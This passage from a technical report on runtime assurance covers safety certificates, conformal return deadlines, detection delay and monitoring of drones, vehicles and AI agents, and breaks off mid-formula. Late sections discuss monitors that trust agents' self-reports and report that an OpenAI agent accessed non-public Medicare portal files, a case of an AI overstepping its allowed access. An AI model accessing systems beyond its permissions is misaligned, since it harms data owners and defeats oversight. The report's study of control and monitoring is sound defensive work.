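A certificate is a proof about a model. Suppose the model and the real system start from the same state, with the same action and disturbance. Let e be an upper limit on the expected distance between the next state in the model and the real one. Since V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance,

E[V(real next state)] ≤ E[V(model's next state)] + L_V·e ≤ V(x) − (ε − L_V·e).

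The real decrease margin is therefore at least ε − L_V·e. If this is positive, the mean return time is at most

V(x)/(ε − L_V·e).

Suppose a neural certificate for the drone has the same values as before, V = 10 at 9 m out and ε = 0.5, but a Lipschitz constant of 3. An expected model error of 0.1 m per step can reduce the margin by 0.3, to 0.2, which raises the bound from 20 seconds to 50. At an error of 1/6 m per step, the margin falls to zero and the certificate no longer gives a bound, though the drone may still return quickly. The simpler function d + 1, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, tolerates much larger errors.

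| Expected model error per step | Bound with Lipschitz constant 1 | Bound with Lipschitz constant 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 s | 20 s |
| 0.05 m | 22 s | 29 s |
| 0.1 m | 25 s | 50 s |
| 0.15 m | 29 s | 200 s |
| 1/6 m | 30 s | None |

The largest error a certificate can tolerate is ε/L_V. Multiplying V by a constant does not raise this limit, because it changes ε and L_V by the same factor. Lechner and colleagues discourage large Lipschitz constants during training to make the grid check easier to pass, which should also make the certificate more tolerant of model error. An operator who receives a neural certificate should ask for L_V as well as V and ε.

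As model error grows, bounds on rare long returns loosen faster than the bound on the mean. If L_V is 3 and the drone moves at most 1 m per second, V can change by up to 3 per second. Without model error, the exponential bound from the previous section guarantees that at most 1% of returns take longer than about 490 seconds. With an error of 0.1 m, that time rises to about 2,460 seconds, five times as long.

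The limit e has to hold at every state outside the envelope, where data are usually scarcest. If an agent spends 99% of its time in its corridor, 99% of its flight records come from there, so a small average error over all flights can hide a large error 15 m outside the corridor, where the recovery controller relies on the model most. Gaussian processes have an advantage because they give wider uncertainty where data are scarce, which makes the shield intervene sooner.

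### Other assumptions and what happens when they fail

Lechner and colleagues assume that each disturbance comes independently from a known distribution. If the real wind blows the drone outwards by 0.1 m per second more than the model predicts, this has the same effect as a model error of 0.1 m. If gusts come in long spells, the wind has to be part of the state, because V must fall on average during a spell too. The Gaussian process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli requires known limits on the disturbance, because the recovery controller keeps the system in the inner region only within those limits. A stronger gust can push the drone out of the region it was supposed to return to. The proof also requires the predicted distributions to be close to normal, which Goodall and Belardinelli find broadly holds in most of the test environments.

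A grid can cover only a bounded set of states. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system never leaves this set, but a real drone could drift past the last grid point, where the verifier has checked nothing. Neustroev and colleagues bound the probability of leaving by V(x) divided by the lowest value of V at the edge. With V = d + 1, a drone 9 m out on a grid that ends at 20 m has a bound of 10/21, or 48%, far above the 5.6 in a million calculated earlier for one wind. Training V to be much higher near the edge would improve the bound, but a steeper V has a larger Lipschitz constant and so tolerates less model error.

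**A frozen policy.** The verifier checks one particular policy, so its proof may not hold after further training. The calculation for model error also covers small updates. If the new policy's actions differ from the old ones by at most η, the next states differ by at most L_f·η and the margin shrinks by at most L_V·L_f·η. An update too large for the margin requires a new proof. A shield's guarantees depend on the recovery controller, not the learned policy, so they still hold when the agent changes. In the experiments with the Gaussian process shield, the agent kept changing throughout training, and its final policy was still unsafe without the shield. An operator can therefore keep updating an agent by certifying the recovery controller and freezing only that.

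**Full state information.** The neural certificates assume that the controller sees the true state, while the Gaussian process shield allows for sensor noise with a known normal distribution. Neither covers a quantity that affects the motion but is missing from the state. Suppose the drone sometimes carries a heavy parcel whose weight the model omits. It might get 0.6 m closer to its envelope each second when empty but only 0.2 m when loaded. A certificate based on the average of 0.4 m would bound the mean return time from 9 m out at 25 seconds, but the correct bound for a loaded drone is 50 seconds.

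## Return deadlines estimated from recorded recoveries

An operator with enough timed returns from real drones can use split conformal prediction to set a deadline for the next return without modelling the drone. The method uses past return times to find a limit that the next one will meet with a chosen probability. The recorded times already reflect whatever the drones carried, whereas a certificate that omits the parcel's weight gives the wrong bound for a loaded drone.

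### Ranking the recorded times

Suppose engineers put the drone 9 m outside its corridor 99 times, in the conditions of ordinary service, and time each return. They want a deadline that the next return will miss with probability at most α = 5%. They sort the n recorded times from shortest to longest and take the one with rank

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99, k is 95, so the 95th shortest time becomes the deadline.

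The next return time and the 99 recorded ones make 100 times. If all 100 were produced in the same way and no two are equal, the next one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the shortest 95, which is exactly when it meets the deadline. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument needs no model of how the wind, the motors and the controller affect return times, because it uses only the order of the times.

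Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, that a finite deadline requires at least (1−α)/α records, which is 19 when α = 5%. With 18 records, k would still be 19, but there would be no 19th recovery time to use as the deadline.

The method is called "split" because engineers can use some records to fit a model that predicts the return time from, say, the wind speed at the exit, and keep the rest for calibration. They then rank the model's errors on the calibration records (actual time minus predicted time) instead of the return times. If the predicted time is 12 seconds and the error with rank k is 9 seconds, the deadline is 21 seconds. A poor model makes the deadlines longer but does not invalidate them. Calibrating on the records used to fit the model would invalidate the deadlines, because the model's errors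 on those records tend to be too small.

### Runs that never recover

The operator has to keep the runs that never recover and give them an infinite return time. The 95th-shortest of 99 times is then finite only if at most four runs failed to recover. If the drone instead returned in 99 of 110 excursions and the operator ranks only those 99, the deadline covers 95% of recoveries but only about 85.5% of all excursions.

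Existing datasets can introduce this error. *FailureSpot* (2026) presents a failure detector for robots whose controller is a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. Its annotators record a recovery time only if the robot resumes normal execution and eventually completes the task. An operator who estimated a return deadline by ranking only these times would leave out every run in which the robot never recovered, or recovered but later failed for another reason.

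Some recordings end early, for example because a technician stops the drone after 40 seconds outside. The operator can safely count such a run as never recovering, because this can lengthen the deadline but never shorten it, and has no effect if the deadline is below 40 seconds. For the total time outside, a recording that ends early gives both a lower and an upper limit. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) gets the upper limit by adding the time remaining to the time already accrued. If a recording ends 40 minutes into a one-hour shift and the drone has spent 3 minutes outside, its final total is between 3 and 23 minutes.

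A deadline set at the exit loses its 95% coverage for excursions that have already lasted 15 seconds, because that group excludes the quick returns. The operator can reapply the rule to the recorded runs that were also still outside at 15 seconds. With 30 such runs, k is 30, so the longest return time becomes the new deadline. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) extends this kind of update to recordings that end early. The method must estimate how the probability of an early end depends on what has happened so far, and its coverage is only approximate until that estimate is good.

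### A deadline instead of a latch

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) uses a conformal deadline to solve a problem with latched switches. Suppose a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, so that a command to turn left turns it right. A controller can detect this only by giving a command and observing the result, and the first attempts may increase the pointing error. If the switch latches at the first breach of a limit, it puts the spacecraft into a safe hold and stops a controller that would have learned to correct the fault.

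Other researchers also let a spacecraft act to find out what is wrong with it. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes s-FEAST, a planning algorithm for identifying faults by "active sensing". The researchers use it on a model spacecraft that floats on air bearings above a very flat floor.

Shojaei's controller infers actuator faults during operation. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults. A runtime shield with nine safety rules surrounds Shojaei's controller, and a model checker verified that the shield's predictions are sound.

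A shield that latched into safe hold could prevent even this controller from recovering. Shojaei therefore added a recovery deadline from split conformal prediction and made the shield account for the controller's adaptation before intervening. The controller then remained 94.5% autonomous, while the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. The 94.5% measures how far the learned controller stayed in charge, not how often it recovered or whether the deadline achieves 95% coverage.

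Waiting for a deadline is acceptable only if nothing catastrophic can happen in the meantime. The operator therefore needs a separately verified backstop that acts at a critical limit, however much time remains. For the drone, the deadline might be 31 seconds and the critical limit 15 m from the corridor. The backstop also has to act while it can still work. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses a model to choose when a robot should switch to recovery, and it excludes any moment after the robot's path has lost its certificate, even if the path later re-enters the certified region.

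With these two triggers, the statistics determine how often the deadline interrupts a recovery, and protection against catastrophe depends on the backstop. If the records are misleading, the operator will stop more recoveries than expected, but the clock will still stop a failing controller after 31 seconds.

Enforcing the deadline also changes later records, because no recorded return can be longer than the deadline. If the operator drops the interrupted runs at each recalibration, the second deadline covers about 95% of 95%, or 90%, of the original excursions, and the tenth covers about 60%. The operator can avoid this by keeping interrupted runs in the records as non-recoveries, or by timing complete recoveries in tests without the deadline.

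### When the next excursion is unlike the recorded ones

The ranking argument assumes that the n recorded times and the next one are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent times from one distribution are exchangeable, but times recorded in summer are not exchangeable with the time a return takes in a winter storm.

#### New faults

For estimating a deadline, the range of conditions recorded matters more than the number of records. Shojaei also tested the controller on faults outside the range used in training, and a retrained version scored only 57–67% on them. If those rates are the shares of runs that ever return, no finite deadline can cover 95% of such faults. Quadrupling the training data from the familiar range made performance on the unfamiliar faults worse. Similarly, more recordings of familiar faults make the deadline estimate more precise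 for those faults but provide no information about others.

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby concludes that certifying an aircraft controller that adapts to damage requires assumptions about the damage. Outside those assumptions, simulation gives only weak assurance. He considers useful assumptions almost impossible to state, because even when part of one flight surface is lost, it may have come off cleanly or still be flapping. An operator who records recoveries has the same difficulty choosing which faults to include.

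Researchers often apply conformal guarantees outside the conditions they assume. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another paper on detecting robot failures, calibrates its alarm on successful runs and states that the limit on false alarms holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. It then tests the alarm on unseen tasks, for which no calibration data exist, and describes this as standard practice.

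Robust conformal prediction, one of the extensions that Lindemann and colleagues describe, allows for a limited change. Suppose no event's probability changes by more than s between the recorded excursions and the next one. Their formula then reduces to the rank

⌈(n+1)(1−α+s)⌉.

If at most 3% of future excursions come from faults absent from the records, s is at most 3%, and the operator sets the deadline at the 98th shortest of the 99 recorded recovery times instead of the 95th. If 5% come from new faults, the records can't support any finite deadline at α = 5%, however many there are, because all the new faults might be permanent.

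Changes to the recovery controller are easier to handle if their effect is known. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) increases the calibrated limit by the most that a new policy can change the score. If an update can lengthen any return by at most 4 seconds, a deadline of 31 seconds becomes 35 seconds.

#### Repeated excursions

Ninety-nine excursions recorded on three windy days are much weaker evidence than one excursion from each of 99 days. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats whole runs of a system as exchangeable and scores each run by its largest error. The operator can do the same for excursions by recording the length of the longest one in each of 99 flights (zero if there was none) and using the 95th shortest as the limit. With probability 95%, every excursion in the next flight will be within that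 limit. This holds even if excursions within a flight depend on each other, as long as the flights are exchangeable.

If conditions keep changing, the operator can use adaptive conformal inference, which updates the error level after each excursion:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

Here eₖ is 1 if the drone missed its kth deadline and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly the rule reacts. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a return on time raises αₖ by 0.0005 and a late one lowers it by 0.0095. These changes cancel when one return in 20 is late. The share of missed deadlines therefore approaches 5% in the long run for any sequence of excursions, although the late returns may all come in one month.

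The adaptive rule is also a poor basis for an excursion limit, because a lower αₖ means a longer deadline. If the drone's motors wear out, the operator gives it more time after each late return, and once αₖ falls to zero there is no deadline. The rule is better suited to forecasting when a drone will return.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard rule because it reacts equally to a near miss and a catastrophic failure. In their version, a failed prediction counts for more if the system has also left its permitted set, and the extra weight is proportional to the cost of that violation. They use this version to choose control actions, and they bound both the long-run share of steps outside the set and the average cost. Neither bound limits how long a single excursion can last.

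#### Adversaries

An attacker who jams the drone's positioning can study its past recoveries and then choose when and how to jam it. In the robust version, s could then be as high as 100%. The adaptive rule still controls the average, but the attacker can decide which excursions miss their deadlines. A worst-case bound covers the attack if its effects stay within the disturbance limits the bound assumes.

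### Coverage for each kind of fault

Suppose gusts cause 90% of excursions and a stuck motor causes 10%. If 99% of gust excursions but only 59% of motor excursions end by a deadline, the deadline still covers 95% of all excursions (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95). Shojaei's two recovery rates allow a similar case. With equal numbers of both faults, 96.1% of runs recover, so a deadline that 95% of runs meet may exist. Only 94.4% of runs with strength faults recover, so no such deadline can exist for those faults alone unless some of the failed runs would have recovered with more time.

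The operator can set a deadline for each kind of fault by ranking its recorded recoveries separately. Each kind then needs at least 19 records for a 95% deadline. The operator must also know the kind of fault when the clock starts, which is difficult if the controller identifies it only during the recovery. Until the fault is identified, the longest deadline among the possible kinds gives at least 95% coverage for each of them. Lindemann and colleagues note that guarantees for each individual input, such as each combination of wind, load and damage, are impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of inputs.

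Weighted conformal prediction adjusts the deadline when known conditions become more or less common. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded excursions happened in calm air and 20 in wind, but half of next season's will happen in wind. Each windy record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each calm record a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The deadline is the return time at which the weights, added from the shortest time upwards, reach 95% of the total, including the weight of the next excursion. If every windy return took longer than every calm one, the deadline moves from the 16th to the 19th of the 20 windy times. This is valid only if returns in each kind of weather take as long as before. Lindemann and colleagues print the ratio for the weights upside down, which would give windy records less weight when wind becomes more common.

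Coverage is also an average over the sets of records the operator might have collected. With 99 continuous return times, the true coverage of the resulting deadline follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. That coverage is below 95% for about 44% of possible record sets and below 90% for about 2.5%. An operator who wants more confidence in the one deadline it will use can take the 98th time instead, which reduces the probability that true coverage is below 95% to just under 4%.

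### What each kind of evidence supports

The Hoeffding bound from the supermartingale certificate gives the drone 9 m out at most a 5% chance of taking 57 seconds or more to return. If the wind is the one in the earlier table, the deadline estimated from 99 recorded returns will typically be close to 33 seconds. This deadline is shorter because it only has to cover the wind that blew during those returns.

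| Permitted probability of a late return | Deadline from the certificate | Fewest records for any finite deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 s | 19 |
| 1% | 71 s | 99 |
| 0.1% | 91 s | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 148 s | 999,999 |

Unlike the certificate, recorded times alone do not bound the mean return time, because they may not include a rare, extremely long excursion. If the recovery controller crashes in one excursion in 1,000, a set of 99 records has about a 91% chance of containing no crash.

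Recorded recoveries support a claim only about the combination of agent, recovery controller and conditions that produced them. A design-time certificate can also cover untested agents. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) assumes a certificate whose probability of failure stays below the same limit for every action-proposing component in a stated class.

The certificate's 57-second deadline depends on the drone gaining half a metre per second on average from every position outside the envelope. The deadline estimated from recorded returns does not depend on this assumption, and the records can provide evidence against it. If 12 of 99 test returns took 57 seconds or more, the operator should doubt the certificate, because that many late returns would occur less than 1% of the time if its assumptions held.

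## Detection delay and imperfect monitoring

The certificate's 57-second deadline and the one estimated from 99 test returns both start when the recovery controller takes over. A real excursion starts earlier, when the drone leaves its corridor. The software that steered the drone out keeps flying it until the monitor detects the exit and the switch hands control to the recovery controller.

### From exit to handover

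The time outside has three parts:

time outside = D + S + T(x_h)

D is the detection delay, S is the time the system takes to decide and switch, and T(x_h) is the return time from x_h, the state at handover. A ranking function or supermartingale bounds only T(x_h), and x_h is often farther out than the state at exit. If V can rise by at most g per second before the handover, it has reached at most V + g(D + S) by then, where V is its value at exit. The bound on the mean becomes

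E[time outside] ≤ V/ε + (1 + g/ε)·E[D + S].

For the drone, g is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each second of delay can add as much as 3 seconds to the bound, made up of the delay itself and 2 seconds to fly back the extra metre.

Suppose the company closes part of the corridor during a flight, leaving the drone 9 m outside with V = 10. If the recovery controller took over immediately, the mean time outside would be at most 20 seconds. But the monitor uses the old map for another 6 seconds while the drone flies outwards at 1 m per second, so V rises to 16. The return then takes at most 32 seconds on average, so the mean time outside is at most 38 seconds. After an ordinary exit, the drone is at most 1 m outside, and the same delay raises the bound from 4 seconds to 22.

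Long excursions also become more likely. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most 1% of returns from 9 m out take longer than about 71 seconds. From 15 m out, that limit rises to about 89 seconds, or 95 with the 6-second detection delay. If detection takes longer than 6 seconds in 1% of excursions, the total can exceed 95 seconds in up to 2% of them, because either detection or the return can take longer than its limit.

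Delay is more dangerous when the agent can build up speed. The vehicle from the first section crosses the edge of its corridor at speed 3, and with immediate braking it stops 4.5 units out. If the agent accelerates outwards for one more unit of time before the brakes come on, the vehicle is already 3.5 units out and moving at speed 4, and it stops 11.5 units out. There are only 10 units of open air beyond the edge, so the delay causes a collision in an excursion that would otherwise have been harmless.

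### Sampling often enough

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, treat detection and recovery as one proof problem. They sort a vehicle's states into four levels of risk, called safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The unverified controller drives in safer states, and a verified one takes over when the monitor finds the vehicle in a safe state. Bad states, such as an imminent crash, would trigger the emergency brakes. If an operator defines the envelope as the safer states, the vehicle is outside it at any other level.

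The first condition is that the sampling interval dt is short enough that the monitor doesn't miss a rise in risk. The strictest form lets the vehicle change risk level at most once between two samples. A looser form also permits brief changes to a neighbouring level, and the loosest requires only that the vehicle cannot pass through a bad state between two samples that both show it to be safe or safer. The looser forms are easier to prove. A shorter interval also makes the condition easier to meet, but it leaves the monitor less time to compute each answer.

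The other condition is time-bounded recoverability. Whenever the vehicle is in a safe state at a sample, it must be in a safer state t samples later, and it must never enter a bad state.

A vehicle can have any number of excursions, and a solver cannot check a drive of unlimited length. Nigam and Talcott therefore prove that it is enough to check every run of t intervals that starts in a safe state. This one-period recoverability implies full recoverability if dt is adequate and the vehicle cannot skip the safe level by moving from a safer state to an unsafe or bad one in a single interval.

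The proof starts with the vehicle in a safer state. While every sample is safer, the adequacy of dt ensures that the vehicle does not enter a bad state between samples. The first sample that is not safer must be safe, because the vehicle cannot skip that level, and the verified controller then takes over. One-period recoverability guarantees that the controller returns the vehicle to a safer state without passing through a bad one. The same argument applies to the next excursion.

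The t intervals start at the sample that detects the exit. The vehicle may have left just after the previous sample, so the excursion can last up to (t + 1)·dt. With dt = 0.1 seconds and t = 5, the maximum is 0.6 seconds.

### What the solver could prove

Nigam and Talcott's software generates constraints describing every possible run, and a solver searches them for a counterexample. The search covers every speed, distance and acceleration that the scenario allows, so if it finishes without finding a counterexample, the property holds. They used an interval of 0.1 seconds throughout and stopped any search after an hour.

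In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Its margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, divided by its current speed. A margin of at least 3 seconds counts as safer, 2 to 3 as safe, 1 to 2 as unsafe, and less than 1 as bad. The proof failed with these definitions because the solver found a counterexample, a car about half a metre from the crossing and barely moving, where the four levels almost coincide. Nigam and Talcott then classed any car that was slow enough or far enough away as safer. With this change, the solver proved that the car always recovers within five intervals and found a case in which four are not enough.

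A car travelling at 10 m per second with a margin of 2 seconds would have 20 m left before the crossing after an emergency stop. Those 20 m stay constant during full braking because the distance to the crossing and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The margin reaches 3 seconds once the car has slowed to 6.7 m per second, which takes 0.42 seconds, or just over four intervals. If safer required a margin of 5 seconds, the car would have to slow to 4 m per second, which takes 0.75 seconds, so five intervals would be too few, as the solver found.

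In the other scenario, one car follows another on a motorway at 60 to 140 km per hour. Nigam and Talcott tried defining the levels either by time gaps like those at the crossing or by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published formula for the distance a following car needs in case the leader brakes. The table gives solver times in brackets.

| Scenario | Can the monitor miss a bad state? | Does the car recover in time? |
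|---|---|---|
| Crossing, revised levels | No (172 s) | Not in 4 intervals (27 s), but in 5 (621 s) |
| Following, RSS, leader brakes at up to 2 m/s² | No (304 s) | In 2 intervals (43 s) |
| Following, RSS, leader brakes at up to 5 m/s², cautious controller | No answer in an hour | Not in 2, 3 or 4 intervals (5 s, 81 s, 1,126 s) |
| Following, RSS, leader brakes at up to 5 m/s², full braking | No answer in an hour | In 2 intervals (38 s) |
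| Following, three sets of time gaps | No for two sets, contradictory for one | Not in 5 intervals (11–12 s) |

An operator needs to know both how quickly the controller recovers and whether the sampling interval is adequate. When the leader can brake at 5 m/s², the controller that always applies full braking recovers in two intervals, but without a proof that the sampling interval is adequate, the theorem gives no bound for a whole drive. The solver also returned no answer on sampling for a leader that makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the case that would worry a safety engineer most.

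Nigam and Talcott report contradictory results for the setting with time gaps of 6, 4 and 2 seconds. They list it as one in which the monitor cannot miss a bad state, but they also report that the car can pass through a bad state between two samples that both show it to be safe. Under their definitions, these claims cannot both be true, so the check should be repeated before anyone relies on that setting.

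### Noisy estimates

A monitor works from estimates of the state, which can be wrong even when the dynamics model is right. Nigam and Talcott repeated the crossing proof with a sensor that misplaces the pedestrian by up to a fixed share of the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The controller in these runs brakes harder to allow for the error. The car still recovered within five intervals with errors of up to 10% or 12.5%, but not with errors of up to 33% or 50%. The proofs for the two smaller error limits each took between 10 and 13 minutes. The model limits the sensor's error, so it does not cover a sensor that misses the pedestrian entirely.

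Suppose the drone's measured position can be off by 2 m in either direction. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the measured d is above zero, a drone that drifts along 1 m outside its corridor might never trigger it. To catch every exit, the monitor has to raise the alarm at a measured d of −2 m, so it will sometimes interrupt a drone that is almost 4 m inside. The monitor also has to wait for a measured d of −2 m before it reports a return. If it reports one at zero, the drone may still be 2 m outside when the delivery software gets control back.

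### Missed detections

Wide margins can make a few missed detections tolerable. Nigam and Talcott set their RSS levels so that a car in a "safer" state can misjudge its risk at two samples in a row without getting too close to the car ahead. A car in a "safe" state can make one such error, and a car in an "unsafe" state can make none.

Suppose the monitor checks the drone once a second, and each check has an independent 20% chance of missing that the drone is outside its envelope. The mean detection delay is then at most 1.25 seconds, and the probability of three misses in a row is 0.8%. Real misses tend to share a cause, which makes long runs more likely. A jammed receiver or an outdated map that causes a miss at one check will probably cause another at the next.

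If the monitor never detects an exit, the recovery controller never takes over, and the time the agent spends outside the envelope has no bound. Even if this happens in only 1 exit in 100, the mean time outside has no finite bound, however good the controller is. A time limit that starts at the monitor's alarm does not help, because these exits never trigger the alarm.

The remedy is a second check that runs regularly, whether or not the monitor has reported anything. For example, a ground radar could compare the drone's position with the corridor once a minute. If the radar always detects a drone outside the corridor, the drone is outside for at most a minute before the handover, and the mean excursion is at most 4 + 3 × 60 = 184 seconds. If the monitor also detects 99% of exits within a second, the bound is about 9 seconds. Both bounds assume that the recovery controller still gains half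 a metre per second when the drone is 60 m out, which a certificate covering only the first 20 m does not establish.

The second check needs its own sensors and maps. The operator should also check the monitor itself, because a crashed monitor sends no alarms, which looks the same as a flight without excursions. A simple timer can raise an alarm when a status message doesn't arrive.

Missed detections also distort the statistics on recorded recoveries. If the monitor's log is the only record, it omits excursions the monitor missed, and its durations for the rest start at detection. A 95% deadline estimated from that log covers 95% of detected excursions, with time counted from the alarm. To estimate the full time outside the envelope, the operator needs the true moment of exit from another source, such as the radar.

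### Certificates that expire during computation

Computing also takes time, and the system keeps moving while the software runs. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose current safety certificate will remain valid for 19 milliseconds, while computing and verifying a new one takes 20. Software that checks only whether the certificate is valid now cannot detect that the new one will arrive too late.

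Malik's solution is to convert the certificate into a remaining time. Let h(x) be a quantity that must stay at or above h_min for the certificate to hold, and suppose h never falls faster than a known rate α(h). Then

Φ(x) = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from h_min to h(x),

is a lower bound on the time before the certificate expires. For a drone that is 5 m inside its corridor and approaches the edge at no more than 1 m per second, Φ is 5 seconds. The same kind of integral earlier gave an upper bound on the drone's arrival time.

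Engineers derive the formula for Φ before deployment, so during operation the software only has to insert the current measurements. Let L be the longest time a new certificate can take, including communication, verification and handoff, and let Δt be the sampling interval. The software starts computing a new certificate when Φ falls to L + 2Δt. Φ was above this threshold at the previous sample and can fall by at most Δt between samples, so it is still above L + Δt when the computation starts, and more than Δt is left when the new certificate arrives. If Φ falls to Δt, the software switches to a verified fallback. With L = 20 and Δt = 5 milliseconds, the software starts the computation when Φ falls to 30 milliseconds and switches to the fallback if Φ falls to 5 milliseconds.

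In a vehicle-braking benchmark, Malik reports a 60.5-fold reduction in evaluation overhead compared with a method that accounts for latency during operation. The proof assumes that L is a true worst case, that the switch to the fallback takes no time, and that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over. If the switch takes 10 milliseconds, both thresholds need to be higher by the same amount. The method does not guarantee that a new certificate will ever pass verification, and if none does, the system ends up in the fallback.

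Return-time bounds need a similar correction. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to compute whether the recovery controller can still bring the drone back in time, the drone may be 2 m farther out by the handover. The calculation should therefore add 2 to V to cover the worst state the drone could have reached by then.

### Monitors that rely on the agent's reports

The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out principles for managing the risks of AI agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hold that continuous monitoring must run independently of the agent and must not rely on its reporting, which is often the easiest way to monitor a software agent. The developer, the cloud platform or an outside party can provide independent monitoring.

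Self-reports can fail without any deception. Suppose the customer-service agent confuses two customers with the same name and opens the wrong one's records. If its summary names the customer it meant to look up, a monitor that reads the summary finds nothing wrong. The database's access log contains the number of the record the agent opened, so a program that checks this number against the customer in the conversation can detect the exit at the same step. If the company runs this check only in a nightly audit, the delay can be a day, during which the agent may handle hundreds of other conversations.

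Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from IBM in which auxiliary agents watch the main agent while it works. This removes the dependence on self-reports, but an auxiliary agent built on the same language model might make the same mistake about the two customers. Human approval can become less reliable as the number of confirmation prompts grows. Both Perplexity and Anthropic have warned of approval fatigue, in which users begin to approve actions without examining them.

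### A delay of almost eight weeks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's later timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament and places the access at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in universal time.

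| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They begin to validate the report |

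OpenAI's detection delay was therefore almost eight weeks. The excursion may have been much shorter, since the dates do not show how long the agent kept its access. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's systems did not detect the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

OpenAI found the access by searching old records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review served as a second check, but it was not scheduled, so without the July attack nothing would have guaranteed that OpenAI found the June access by any particular date. A weekly search of the same records, if it had detected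 the activity, would have cut the delay to about a week plus the time the search took.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that the access happened in June and concedes that it should have handled its response better. The company's own assessment, as IT-Online reports, is that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for urgent review.

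The response was also delayed after detection. Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, which then went unread for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Only the agency could repair the portal, so the decision and switching time for that part of the recovery included every day the agency remained uninformed.

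## Setting a limit on time outside the envelope

Once an operator knows how long detection and recovery can take, it can set an excursion limit, which is a timer and an action to take when the timer runs out. The operator first has to decide whether the recovery controller takes over as soon as the monitor detects the exit, or the agent keeps control for a limited time and tries to return by itself.

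### Switching at the first exit or allowing an excursion

Switching at the first exit makes most sense when the agent's next action could do permanent harm. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope for business agents under which a run complies only if every step does. One of their examples is an agent that looks for money laundering, which may file a report on a suspicious customer but must never tell the customer about it. Allowing ten seconds outside the envelope would be pointless because nobody can take back a disclosure. Even an immediate switch can only prevent the next disclosure, so the operator also has to check each message before the agent sends it.

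The operator also knows least about the agent once it is outside the envelope, because most of the tests behind the approval took place inside it. The agent may not try to return, like the one in the water-tank experiment. If the recovery controller is certified only for states near the edge, waiting can let the system move into states where recovery is no longer guaranteed.

Allowing an excursion is easiest to justify when the harm is reversible and interrupting the agent would cause serious problems, or when the agent is better than the recovery controller at returning to the envelope. Pilots would probably have turned off a collision avoidance system that interrupted them unnecessarily even once. Shojaei's spacecraft controller could correct actuator faults only if the shield gave it time. Some tasks also require the agent to leave its envelope.

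If the harm is reversible and grows steadily, the operator can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a handover. Suppose each second outside the envelope costs the delivery company 1 dollar in delays to other aircraft, and each handover costs 30 dollars because the parcel goes back to the depot. Waiting is cheaper if the agent would return within 30 seconds, and an immediate handover is cheaper if it would take longer, but the company doesn't know in advance how long the agent will take. If it waits 30 seconds and then hands over, it never pays more than twice what the better choice would have cost.

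This calculation assumes that a handover has the same consequences after 30 seconds as it does immediately. That is not true for the drone in wind, where each second of delay can add 3 seconds to the bound on the mean time outside. For most physical agents, the operator should therefore hand over at the first detected exit and apply the time limit to the recovery. The operator should leave the agent in control only for a specific reason, such as a task that requires excursions or evidence that the agent returns sooner than the recovery controller would.

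### The clock rule

*Filtering for Liveness* gives a rule for agents that do have such a reason. Let T be the longest excursion the operator permits, and let T_b be the time the recovery controller needs to bring the system back to the target set. A clock starts when the system leaves the set and resets to zero when it returns. The agent keeps control while the clock is below T − T_b. If the system is still outside when the clock reaches that value, the recovery controller takes over with T_b remaining.

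The rule works only if T_b is still enough at the moment of handover, and a filter on the agent's actions ensures this. Let h(x) be a function that is zero or more inside the target set and negative outside it. Let φ(x) be the state the system would reach if the recovery controller took over at x and ran for T_b. Then

r(x) = h(φ(x))

is zero or more exactly when a recovery that started now would end inside the target. The filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest available action for which

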